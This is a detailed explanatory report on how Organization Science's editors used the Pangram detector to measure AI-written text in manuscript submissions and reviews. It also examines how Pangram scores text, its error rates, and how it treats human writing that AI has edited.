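# How Organization Science used the Pangram detector to measure AI text in its submissions and reviews

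## What the journal's editors studied and why

Organization Science is an academic journal of research on management and organizations. In April 2026, four of its editors published *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated writing in manuscripts submitted to the journal and in expert reviewers' reports on them. They asked how much of this writing had come from AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and whether the journal was now receiving better research or just more of it. They concluded that it was just receiving more. Submissions rose 42%, the prose became harder to read, and by February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. Editors rejected about 70% of the most heavily AI-written manuscripts without review, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI text. More than 30% of recent reviews also showed some AI writing,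 and the AI-written ones contained more about theory and less about data. All of these findings about AI depend on Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from a text's wording how much AI contributed to it.

### The editors and their suspicion

The idea for the study came from a meeting of journal editors in Hong Kong. Alex Murray, one of the four editors behind the study, recalled in Lundquist College of Business' *The AI Deluge Upending Academia* that editors there struggled to describe a new kind of manuscript, which was dense and hard to follow but turned out on a second reading to contain very little. Joel Baum of the University of Toronto called such papers "research-shaped objects". Editors at other journals had the same impression, but "no one had the hard evidence", Lamar Pierce said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*. Claudine Gartenberg, quoted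 in Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*, said the group wasn't trying to make a point and wanted to put "some facts to this feeling", though the editors already had a negative impression of these manuscripts before they began the study.

Gartenberg (Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania) and Murray (University of Oregon) are senior editors of the journal. Sharique Hasan (Duke University) is a deputy editor, and Pierce (Washington University in St. Louis) is editor-in-chief. The four make up the journal's AI Task Force, which Hasan chairs. INFORMS, an association for operations research and analytics, publishes the journal.

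As editors, the task force could see everything authors submitted, along with the reviews and decisions. Outsiders rarely get this material, and someone who studies published articles sees only what survived selection and revision. But the four were studying a process they run themselves, and some of the decisions in the data are presumably their own.

If there is a flood of papers, the journal is also a likely place to find it. It is one of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank business schools, and many schools count articles in such journals when deciding on tenure, promotion or bonuses.

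### From submission to decision

A managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor, a generalist within a broad subfield, then decides whether the paper should go forward and, if so, which senior editor should handle it. The senior editor knows the topic better and can either reject the paper or send it to reviewers. Reviewers write comments and recommend a decision, but the editor makes the decision. When an editor rejects a manuscript before any reviewer sees it, this is called a desk rejection. A manuscript that does well in review typically receives a "revise and resubmit", an invitation to rework it and send it back.

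In 2024, papers that escaped desk rejection waited an average of 72 days for a decision (Organization Science, 2025). The task force considered this wait a real burden on authors, and inferred that a submission reflects what its authors believe about its quality. That inference seems fair for an author with one paper and a tenure deadline, but less convincing for someone with several papers under review, who loses little if one is rejected quickly.

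Pierce became editor-in-chief in January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, as Miller (2022) had announced in *Lamar Pierce named editor-in-chief of Organization Science*. That same month, the editors changed the review process to streamline it and reduce the editor-in-chief's power over decisions, according to an Organization Science newsletter apparently from autumn 2023. Comparing rejection rates before and after ChatGPT would therefore mix the effect of AI with the effects of the new editor and review process. The task force's main breakdown of outcomes avoids this by using only manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release.

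### What the detector and the statistics are for

An AI-text detector is a classifier that predicts from a text's wording whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) compares the problem to COVID-19 testing, through which the general public learned about false positives and false negatives. Here, a false positive is human writing that the detector labels as AI, and a false negative is AI writing that it labels as human. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

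How much these errors matter depends on the use. Take an invented batch of 1,000 abstracts, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector that flags 1% of human texts and misses 10% of AI texts. It will flag 9 human abstracts and 90 AI ones, 99 in all. As an estimate of how many AI abstracts the batch contains, that is nearly perfect. For the nine people who wrote their own abstracts it is a false accusation. (The near-perfect total is partly luck. With only 10 AI abstracts in the batch, the same detector would flag about 19.)

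The task force used Pangram to report trends across thousands of texts and drew no conclusions about individual ones. It mainly used Pangram's AI score, which runs from 0 for fully human-written to 1 for fully AI-generated, so it did not have to classify every text as one or the other. In a later Organization Science essay, *More Versus Better, Part III*, the four editors acknowledged "obvious concerns" about detectors' accuracy and suggested that the field should decide what balance of false positives and false negatives it can accept.

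The task force included a placebo period, January 2021 to November 2022, to see how the detector behaves on the journal's own prose from before ChatGPT was available. Almost no text from this period should score as AI, and any that does is probably a false positive. The placebo period cannot show how much AI writing from 2025 the detector misses, or whether people who now read a lot of chatbot prose have started to write like it.

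Throughout the study, the task force used the standard deviation, which measures how widely values typically spread around their average. Readability formulas give scores on scales that mean little to most people, so the task force reported changes in standard deviations instead. It found that the readability of abstracts fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. If scores follow a bell curve, a text that far below the average is harder to read than about nine in ten others.

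Fixed effects, the other tool, are regression terms that limit a comparison to cases with something in common. Some editors reject more papers than others, and the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. If the new editors happened to be stricter, AI-written manuscripts would look worse for that reason alone, because most of those manuscripts arrived late. An editor fixed effect addresses this by comparing manuscripts that the same editor handled. Fixed effects for the quarter, author, reviewer or manuscript work the same way. However, none of them removes differences within the group. If an author writes the good papers by hand and uses AI for the weak ones, AI will look harmful even in a comparison of that author's own work.

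### The texts

The data cover January 2021 to February 2026 and include 6,957 first-round submissions by 11,887 authors, and reviews by 2,519 reviewers. The task force left out revised versions, so the submissions show what authors wrote before this journal's editors and reviewers asked for changes.

For most submissions, the task force scored only the abstract because the full manuscripts are PDFs in ScholarOne, the journal's online submission and review system, which does not allow automated downloads. Scoring every full manuscript and every review would have required downloading nearly 20,000 PDFs and spending, by the task force's estimate, another $10,000. The task force scored 230 full manuscripts to check whether abstracts were a reasonable substitute. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* lists AI scores for 6,737 abstracts, 220 fewer than there were submissions. The task force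 did not explain the gap, but at 3% it is too small to matter much.

The same obstacle limited the sample of reviews. Reviewers can type or paste their report into ScholarOne or upload it as a PDF, and the task force scored only the reports entered as text, which make up 79% of all reviews. The reviewers who enter text may differ from those who upload files. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot might well paste it in rather than upload it, so the sample could overstate AI use among reviewers. This is a guess, since the task force did not compare the two groups.

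It is not entirely clear how many reviews that 79% represents. Gartenberg and colleagues write in their introduction of "10,389 text-inputted reviews", which would mean that 10,389 counts only the typed reports. In their data description, however, they give the 79% and then state that the submissions were "reviewed 10,389 times", which could mean all reports. Press accounts also differ. Cohen reports 10,389 text-entry reviews, while Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) reports about 10,400 reviews in total and "over 8,000" that the researchers analysed, presumably because 79% of 10,389 is about 8,200. The appendix's descriptive statistics cover only submissions, so they do not resolve the question.

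The typed-only reading is the more likely one. The introduction is explicit, and two rough calculations, neither of them the task force's own, point the same way:

- One of the study's regressions compares reviews by the same reviewer and reviews of the same manuscript, and uses 7,570 of them. A reviewer with a single scored review offers nothing to compare and drops out. From a starting point of 8,200 only about 640 reviews would have dropped out, which looks low for a pool of 2,519 volunteers.
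- About 3,800 manuscripts got past the desk. If 10,389 is the total, each received 2.7 reviews on average. If it counts typed reviews alone, the total is about 13,150, or 3.5 each. The second figure sits better with the midyear report of Organization Science (2024), by which 92% of reviewed papers come back with three or more reviews. This clue is weak, because some manuscripts were still waiting for reviews and the count may include reviews of revised versions.

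### Publication, money and tools

*More Versus Better* is an editorial. The journal received, revised and accepted it on a single day, 2 April 2026, which is too quick for the review that other manuscripts go through, and published it online on 27 April. In Organization Science's *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), Pierce described producing the full paper within a month. The task force says that nearly all the reviews it received while preparing the text questioned whether its formulas measure writing quality. It also thanks eight people for comments, at least three of whom appear on Organization Science's *Editorial Board*, one as a deputy editor. The study has therefore had friendly criticism from colleagues, and it deserves as much trust as a well-discussed working paper.

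Wharton and Duke's Fuqua School of Business paid for the research. Pangram contributed technical support and research credits, meaning free or discounted use of its detector. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when a respected journal uses its product and finds a lot of AI text, though nothing suggests that Pangram influenced the results. Under its agreement with the journal, Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them and did not use them to train its general model. Lawyers for INFORMS confirmed that the project complied with the publisher's privacy policy, and Duke's ethics board ruled that the project was not research on human subjects.

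The four disclosed that they also used AI themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, helped write the scripts that merged the data, calculated readability, sent batches of text to Pangram and cut manuscripts into sections. It also helped with the code for the statistical analysis. The four reviewed all of the code. They used Claude to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing, and Grammarly for light copyediting. When Pierce announced the study, he called the group "avid users of AI", so they were probably not motivated by a simple grudge against the technology. The use of AI for code is a more practical concern than its use for phrasing, because a mistake in a script could shift thousands of scores at once. Outsiders would have trouble finding such a mistake, because the task force published only aggregated results for reasons of confidentiality and nobody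 outside the journal can score the same abstracts again.

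## How Pangram turns a text into a score

The task force used Pangram 3.1, a model that the Brooklyn company Pangram Labs released on 16 January 2026. For each passage, the model returns the AI score, a label (one of four, from human-written to AI-generated), and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. The score estimates how heavily AI shaped the passage. The task force often writes it as a percentage, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that AI wrote 40% of the words.

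### From "AI or not" to "how much AI"

Many early detectors used a language model to measure how predictable a text was, and flagged the text if most of its words were easy to predict. According to Pangram, this method failed on the Declaration of Independence because language models process that document thousands of times during training. The models can easily predict each next word, so the detectors labelled the whole document as AI.

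Pangram instead trains a classifier on examples of human and AI prose, so that it learns differences in style. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes an early version that classified text as either human or AI. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbot prose was common. For each human text they used in training, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. For example, a three-star restaurant review would be paired with an AI-written three-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the classifier might have learned to distinguish the texts by topic or length instead of style.

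Generating an AI counterpart, or mirror, for all 28 million human documents would have cost far too much, and most pairs would have been too easy for the model to learn anything from. Emi and Spero therefore trained a first model on a smaller sample and ran it over the remaining human texts. They generated mirrors for the texts it wrongly flagged as AI, added both the texts and their mirrors to the training set, and repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving. This technique, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate on held-out human texts from 2.29% to 0.02%.

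The binary design had no suitable category for text that a person drafted and a chatbot reworded. It could give such a text a middling score, but that score indicated uncertainty about whether AI wrote it. Version 2's labels likewise included "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI", as listed in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Version 3 has "Lightly AI-Assisted" and "Moderately AI-Assisted", which describe how much AI helped. Spero (2026) warned developers in *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide* that the old and new scores are not equivalent and that more texts would now score in the middle of the range.

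For a while Pangram used both kinds of model. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) used the older kind on papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference and the newer kind on the reviews. The result for a paper was the percentage of its segments that the classifier flagged, while each review got a category for how much AI had contributed to it. Comparing Pangram figures from different studies therefore requires checking which kind of result each study reports.

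### Learning the size of an edit

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method behind version 3 of Pangram. Three of its four authors also wrote the model card for Pangram 3.1, so the evidence for the method comes largely from the company that sells the detector.

The paper separates two kinds of mixed text, which Pangram illustrates with a restaurant review. In the first kind, a person writes the first half of the review and ChatGPT adds the second, so there is a clear boundary and someone who knew the history could mark every sentence as human or AI. In the second kind, a person writes a short review and asks ChatGPT to make it more detailed. The ideas in the draft are still the person's, but the wording is a blend with no such boundary, so it makes very little sense to ask what share of the words AI wrote. Thai and colleagues therefore chose to predict how much AI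 had changed a text from the human original.

The training set contains 18,810 human-written texts, 22,381 AI-edited ones and 18,809 fully AI-generated ones. The human texts are news, reviews, creative writing and educational web pages. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited them according to 303 different instructions, and also wrote the fully AI-generated texts as counterparts to the human ones.

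Some of the 303 instructions resemble what a management scholar might type, such as "Adjust for a peer-reviewed academic journal", but people wrote only 29 of them and language models wrote the rest. Just six concern grammar and mechanics, and they account for 400 of the edited training texts, or under 2%. It is a pity that the dataset has so little light correction, since that is probably one of the most common things researchers use AI for. The dataset also has no journal abstracts, although Pangram trained its commercial model on a wider collection that includes scientific papers.

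Thai and colleagues had both the original and the edited version of each text, so they could measure the size of the edit. They tried two measures:

- **Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the lists for the original and the edited version, their cosine distance is $d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$. It is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
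- **Soft n-grams.** This measure compares short phrases in the two versions and allows for phrases that are similar without being identical. The fewer phrases match, the larger the edit.

Some edits are too small to detect, such as one added comma. After inspecting examples, the researchers decided to treat any cosine distance up to 0.03 as fully human. At the other end, a distance of 0.15 best separated the heaviest edits from full AI mirrors, so they treated anything above that as fully AI-generated. Between these limits the training target $t$ rises in a straight line:

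$$t = \frac{d - 0.03}{0.15 - 0.03}$$

In its simplest form, the training objective is to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i - f_\theta(y_i)\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the edited text and $f_\theta(y_i)$ is the model's prediction of the size of the edit. Training penalizes large errors disproportionately more than small ones. The researchers used the original text to calculate the right answer, but the model must work from the edited text alone, since an editor who receives a manuscript has no earlier draft to compare it with.

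For the version that performed best, Thai and colleagues sorted the edit sizes into four buckets and trained the model to assign a probability $p_j$ to each bucket. They calculated the score as a weighted average, $\hat{s} = \sum_j p_j m_j$, where $m_j$ is the midpoint of bucket $j$. This version correctly classified 90.2% of texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 85.7% for direct prediction of the edit size using the same underlying language model. Its accuracy was about 94% in separating human text from text with any AI involvement. Pangram's older binary model had 73.0% accuracy on the three-way task and was especially inaccurate on edited text.

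To test whether this measure of an edit's size matches what people mean by "more AI", the researchers hired three people with a lot of experience of AI text and asked them which of two edited texts AI had changed more. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With cosine distance counted as a fourth annotator, alpha was 0.67, which by a common rule of thumb is about the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. It dropped to 0.50 when they sorted the distances into four buckets. Experienced readers therefore agree only roughly with the measure, and a model trained to predict it has the same limitation.

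### Inside Pangram 3.1

Pangram 3.1 applies this method in a commercial product. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.1*, the model card, describe the process, which for a short text goes as follows:

1. Pangram converts the characters to a standard format and ignores capitalisation and spacing. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A decoder-only transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. That is roughly 750 words of English.
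3. A chatbot would now predict the next token. In Pangram, a final layer called a classification head produces K numbers instead, one for each level of AI involvement. These numbers are known as logits.
4. Pangram adjusts the logits to make false positives less likely, and decodes them into one of the four labels. The passage also gets its AI score.

The card does not give the value of K or the exact formula for the score. The formula is probably the weighted average from *EditLens*, but Pangram may have changed the details.

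Pangram's "Lightly AI-Assisted" label covers surface changes such as corrected grammar, updated phrasing and translation. "Moderately AI-Assisted" means that AI may have rewritten large parts of the text or added content. "AI-Generated" includes both text that came straight from a chatbot and human drafts that AI rewrote so thoroughly that it became the main author. Pangram (2025) admitted when announcing these categories that drawing the line between them is "more of an art than a science".

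### What a score of 0.4 means

On the *EditLens* scale, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.078. This is the distance between two versions of a text, and the calculation doesn't count words. AI could replace most of the words in a paragraph with close synonyms and barely change its meaning, or keep every sentence and add a long one that changes the meaning a lot.

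Pangram's own examples show how quickly the score climbs. The company took a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, had ChatGPT edit it in three ways, and scored the results with Pangram 3.0:

| Request to ChatGPT | AI score | Pangram's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for submission to a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
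| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

A scholar might well make the first request the night before submitting a paper. Pangram classifies the result as lightly edited, but its score of 0.52 falls in the task force's 30–70% band, which Gartenberg and colleagues describe as giving AI "substantially more control". The score comes from version 3.0, and version 3.1 might score the same paragraph somewhat differently. Still, Thai and colleagues also found large increases when they tested *EditLens* on 412 texts. A single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average.

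The score also can't show who wrote the first draft. In another test from the same paper, experts revised AI-generated text by hand, and its score fell by 0.33 on average. A text that scores 0.4 might therefore be a human draft that AI polished or an AI draft that a person revised.

There is a further ambiguity, because the score is an average over probabilities. Take two invented texts and the four *EditLens* buckets, with their midpoints rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

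| | Bucket 1 (midpoint 0.125) | Bucket 2 (0.375) | Bucket 3 (0.625) | Bucket 4 (0.875) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Text B | 63% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 0.40 |

For text A, the model assigns most of its probability to limited AI editing. For text B, it assigns substantial probability both to AI having done almost nothing and to AI having done almost everything. The task force acknowledges that an abstract's score "blends" confidence that AI was involved with an estimate of how much. Pangram's separate confidence rating might help tell such cases apart, but the task force built its measures on the score.

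The score can still track a trend. If authors start to use more AI, the average score of thousands of abstracts should go up, whatever mixture of editing, drafting and uncertainty produces the increase. But an increase in the average from 0.1 to 0.3 would not mean that AI now writes an extra fifth of the words.

### Long documents and single abstracts

A full manuscript is too long for the model to process at once, so Pangram divides it into windows. For texts over 1,024 tokens, Pangram 3.1 uses an algorithm called Adaptive Boundaries. It first scores overlapping windows of a fixed size. Where the result is uncertain, or where neighbouring windows get different labels, it scores smaller windows to locate the boundary between human and AI text. It then groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores and returns them as passages that do not overlap.

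The task force describes windows of about 400 words and combines their scores into an average weighted by word count:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of words in window $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. Suppose an 8,000-word manuscript has 20 equal windows. If AI wrote five of them, scoring 0.9 each, and a person wrote the other fifteen, scoring 0.02 each, the manuscript gets 0.24. That is close to the true AI share of 25%. But a manuscript that AI lightly edited from beginning to end, with 0.24 in every window, gets the same score. The task force treats the average as an approximation of the proportion of text with AI characteristics, which works for the first manuscript and not for the second.

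Pangram also reports the fractions of a document that it classifies as human, AI-assisted and AI-generated, in three fields that add up to 1. Spero recommends these fractions over averaged scores. The two can differ considerably. *More Versus Better* had an average score of 8.8%, but Pangram classified it as "100% Human". The editors attribute much of the 8.8% to AI-written definitions of their writing measures.

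The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a major AI conference, used "AI score" for yet another quantity, the percentage of windows that a later version of Pangram classified as AI-generated. They warned that a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote all of the text, since a window can count as AI-generated even if a person wrote part of it. Scores also depended heavily on window size. With the default of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% when windows were about 100 words. Some of that drop came from missed AI text, because the shorter windows also lowered the average score of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT from 100% to 91%.

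Most of the task force's data consists of abstracts, which usually fit into one window. Each window gets a single label, so the fraction fields would put an entire abstract in one category, which makes the graded score a sensible choice. But Pangram can't separate passages within a window. Its resolution is about 75 words, so if a person writes most of an abstract and ChatGPT adds the last two sentences, the whole abstract gets one score. That score might be the same as the score of an abstract that AI had lightly polished throughout.

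### Minimum length, caution and awkward texts

Pangram 3.1 accepts texts of at least 75 words, which is also the length of the shortest texts in the *EditLens* dataset. An abstract of 150 or 200 words meets this minimum, but it gives the model much less evidence than a manuscript does because it contains fewer of the small choices that make up a writing style.

Emi and colleagues designed the model to lean towards calling a text human. They weighted errors differently during training and calibrated the model to be five times as likely to miss an AI text as to flag a human one. This ratio doesn't show how common either error is, and it doesn't hold for every type of text. In the company's own tests on academic writing, Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged 0.03% of human texts and missed no AI texts, which is the reverse of the intended pattern.

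The task force argues that, because of this design, its figures would if anything understate AI writing in 2026. That seems right for texts from new language models that Pangram has not yet been trained to recognise. It is less clear for edited text, where the difficulty is judging how much AI contributed.

The model card also lists kinds of writing that are more prone to false positives:

- bullet-point lists
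- instructions and technical manuals
- tables of contents and reference sections
- templated or automated writing
- dense mathematical equations

An abstract in ordinary paragraphs avoids all of these problems. Full manuscripts have reference sections, and some have pages of equations. They also come as PDFs, and Pangram advises using a plain-text or Word version instead when one exists, because text-extraction errors can affect the result. Reviews often consist of numbered comments, and those that follow a standard template may look slightly more machine-written than they are.

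### Trying it at home

Readers will have trouble reproducing the scores because Pangram automatically moved users of version 3.0 to 3.1 and later released newer models, including the one described in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also began to normalise the score with that version. On the new scale, a score up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 or more means AI, and 0.5 separates light from moderate assistance.

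Earlier scores could not be interpreted so simply. The Ishiguro paragraph, at 0.52, counted as lightly edited, while a sample response in Pangram's *V3 API* documentation labels a window at 0.45 as moderately AI-assisted. That sample window is only four words long, so its numbers are probably placeholders. The task force set its own cut-offs of 15%, 30% and 70%, which would need to be adjusted for version 3.3.

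Readers can experiment with the method because Pangram has released the *EditLens* dataset, the training code and two small models that run on a MacBook, all free for non-commercial use. The larger model classified 89.5% of texts correctly on the three-way test, compared with 92.0% for the commercial Pangram 3.2. A reader could take a few abstracts from before 2022, ask a chatbot to proofread some and rewrite others, and compare the scores before and after.

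## How often Pangram errs, and how it treats edited text

The task force supported its choice of detector with a figure from Pangram and an audit by two economists, but the most informative test is the placebo period, which uses the journal's own prose. Together, this evidence suggests that Pangram rarely gives human writing a high AI score. Lower scores are less reliable, and the error rates also depend on whether human writing reworded by AI should count as AI text.

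### Pangram's own figures

Gartenberg and colleagues write that Pangram reports 99.84% accuracy on human-written text. That number is not in the model card for Pangram 3.1, the version they used. It comes from the announcement of version 3.0 in December 2025, in which Pangram broke down its results on human-written essays:

| Label | Share of human-written essays |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 99.84% |
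| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.14% (1 in 700) |
| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.013% (1 in 7,500) |
| Fully AI-generated | 0.0064% (1 in 15,000) |

The false positive rate is therefore 0.16% if every AI label counts as an error, and most of those errors are the mildest kind. The announcement does not give the number of essays or their source. Version 3.1 requires more AI involvement to apply the "Lightly AI-Assisted" label, so it would probably make fewer errors on the same essays.

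In the model card, Emi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.03% on academic writing, with Pangram flagging about 19 of 62,971 English texts. The rate was 0.05% on biomedical papers and 3.5% on poetry. Academic writing is the closest match to a management journal, but the card doesn't define which labels count as a false positive or specify whether the academic texts came from the same collections as the training data, which would make the test easier.

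Both figures seem to describe Pangram's labels, but the task force sorted abstracts by score. This is a bigger problem for the study because neither figure shows how often a human-written abstract scores above 15%, the task force's lowest cutoff.

### The economists' audit

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram and three other detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. The economists then varied the score at which a passage counted as AI:

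| Cutoff | Human passages that Pangram flagged | AI passages that Pangram missed, by language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.45% to 1.41% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.31% to 2.72% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.61% to 3.82% |

The 0.10% in the first row corresponds to two passages. The task force quotes the full range of false negative rates, from 0.45% to 3.8%. The worst case, 3.8%, is the result for Gemini at the strictest cutoff.

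These are excellent results, but the passages were quite unlike journal abstracts, and none were academic. Half were excerpts from novels, averaging 967 words. The rest were news articles, blogs, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. An abstract of 150 or 200 words is closest in length to the blogs (199 words on average) and the restaurant reviews (133 words).

Pangram separated AI from human text less cleanly in the restaurant reviews than in the novel excerpts. AI-written novel excerpts scored 1.00 higher on average than human ones, the largest gap possible, but the gap for restaurant reviews was only 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the language model. A short text by a chatbot can therefore get a middling score even if no human worked on it. This matters because the task force used the score itself as its main measure.

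The audit also came out three months before Pangram 3.0, so it tested the older binary model, and it included no AI-edited text. The task force argued that the newer version it used should be at least as accurate, especially on submissions from the years when people used older language models. This is a reasonable argument for text that a chatbot wrote from scratch, but the audit doesn't show how well version 3 handles edited drafts.

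### The journal's abstracts from before ChatGPT

The placebo period fills part of this gap. The task force reports that nearly all submissions from before ChatGPT scored as human, apart from some "idiosyncratic noise", but gives no error rate. Readers can work one out from two of its tables. The online appendix gives the share of all 6,737 scored abstracts in each AI band, and the main paper gives the number of manuscripts in each band after ChatGPT's release. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2,022 abstracts, which is exactly the number of pre-ChatGPT submissions in one of the appendix's regressions. The counts below are approximate because the appendix rounds its shares, and the calculation is not the task force's own:

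| AI band | Abstracts from the placebo period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | about 1,915 | 94.7% |
| 15–30% | about 98 | 4.8% |
| 30–70% | about 11 | 0.5% |
| 70% or more | about 0 | 0% |

A score of 70% or more is therefore strong evidence of AI writing, and a score of 30% or more is fairly strong evidence. A score of 15% or more is weaker evidence, because about 5.3% of these abstracts reached it, over 30 times the 0.16% in Pangram's announcement. Grammar software or machine translation, which existed before ChatGPT, may account for some of these scores, but most are probably false positives.

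Gartenberg and colleagues also used the placebo period to test for bias against non-native writers. Among manuscripts handled by the same editor, they compared teams whose authors all worked outside the main English-speaking countries with all other teams. If Pangram mistook non-native English for AI prose, the first group would have scored higher even before ChatGPT. Its average score was 0.003 lower, with a standard error of 0.003, so there was no sign of bias. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's average rose by 0.063 more than the other group's.

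The task force concluded that these teams now use more AI. That seems right, because the detector gave similar results for both groups when neither had a chatbot.

An institution's location is only a rough guide to its authors' first language, because a non-native speaker at an American university counts in the English-speaking group. The test also covers only prose written without AI help. A draft in weaker English may need more correction, so the same request to fix the language could lead an AI to change more of the text and produce a higher score.

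Pangram's own evidence on non-native writers is weaker. Version 3.1 flagged none of 91 essays by non-native writers, but with so few essays the true false positive rate could be as high as 3%. Pangram also warns in its model card against relying on public test sets, since developers can train on them. Masrour and colleagues list fewer false positives on non-native writing among the improvements in version 3.3, which suggests that earlier versions made such errors.

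Translated text is even harder to score. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.1 counts AI translation as light AI assistance, while the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts it out of scope. If an author writes an abstract in Korean and has a chatbot translate it, the correct score is unclear.

### Old essays and old web pages

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a similar placebo test in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They used Pangram 3.1 to check another detector's results on essays from a US public policy master's program, whose applicants write at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, Pangram labelled no more than 0.1% of essays "AI", and between 1.4% and 2.8% either "AI" or "mixed". As with the journal's abstracts, errors were very rare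 for the strongest label and much more common for the weaker ones.

A later version, Pangram 4, did better on a different kind of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran it on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged two, even with "mixed" results counted as flags.

The larger of the free models that Pangram released did worse. With its cutoff set to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections, it flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages and 28.5% of old bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, probably because the model reacted to page templates. An error rate from a test collection can therefore be several times too low for the texts a researcher wants to study, which is a good reason to trust the error rate from the journal's placebo period over Pangram's published figures.

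### What happens when AI rewords an abstract

The most relevant test of edited text is by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each. It reworded the abstract on its own, reworded it with the full article for context, and wrote a fresh abstract from the article. The researchers scored everything with Pangram 3.2 and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag:

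| Version of the abstract | Flagged, 2013–15 | Flagged, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Published original | 0% | 14.9% |
| Reworded from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Reworded with the article for context | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% |

Pangram separated the old originals from the AI versions very well, but it also flagged most human-written abstracts that AI had only reworded. On the task force's scale, a reworded abstract would usually fall in the 30–70% band or higher.

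Pangram was right that AI shaped the wording, but its flag is misleading if it is taken to mean that AI did the author's thinking. Karr and colleagues present the rewording as a stand-in for the AI help that many guidelines allow, but they asked Gemini to do more than proofread. It was told to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes. The results therefore don't show how Pangram treats an abstract when AI has only corrected its grammar.

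A different cutoff would not help much. When the researchers raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram still flagged 79.8% of recent reworded abstracts, down from 85.1%, and 14.9% of recent originals, down from 15.8%.

The 14.9% is harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues labelled every published original as human, but nobody recorded whether AI was used to write the recent ones. A flag could be a false positive or a correct detection, so the researchers rightly avoid calling the 14.9% a false positive rate. The results varied widely by discipline: Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent originals in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology.

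Karr and colleagues take these differences as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. But Pangram flagged none of their 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the usual style of those fields does not seem to trigger it. A simpler explanation is that researchers in those fields now use AI more for their abstracts, though these data cannot rule out that people have started to write more like chatbots.

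Scores also rose with the share of long words (ten or more characters) and the share of words from a standard list of academic vocabulary. Both correlations were about 0.3 and remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the abstract. This matters for the study because long words also lower a text's readability score. But Karr and colleagues calculated the correlations on originals and AI versions together. If Gemini uses more long words than people do, the correlation would appear even if long words did not raise Pangram's scores for human-written text.

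Editing and generation also may not belong on a single scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that word use was more evenly spread. Editing increased variety only slightly and lowered entropy, so its effect on style was not just a weaker version of generation's.

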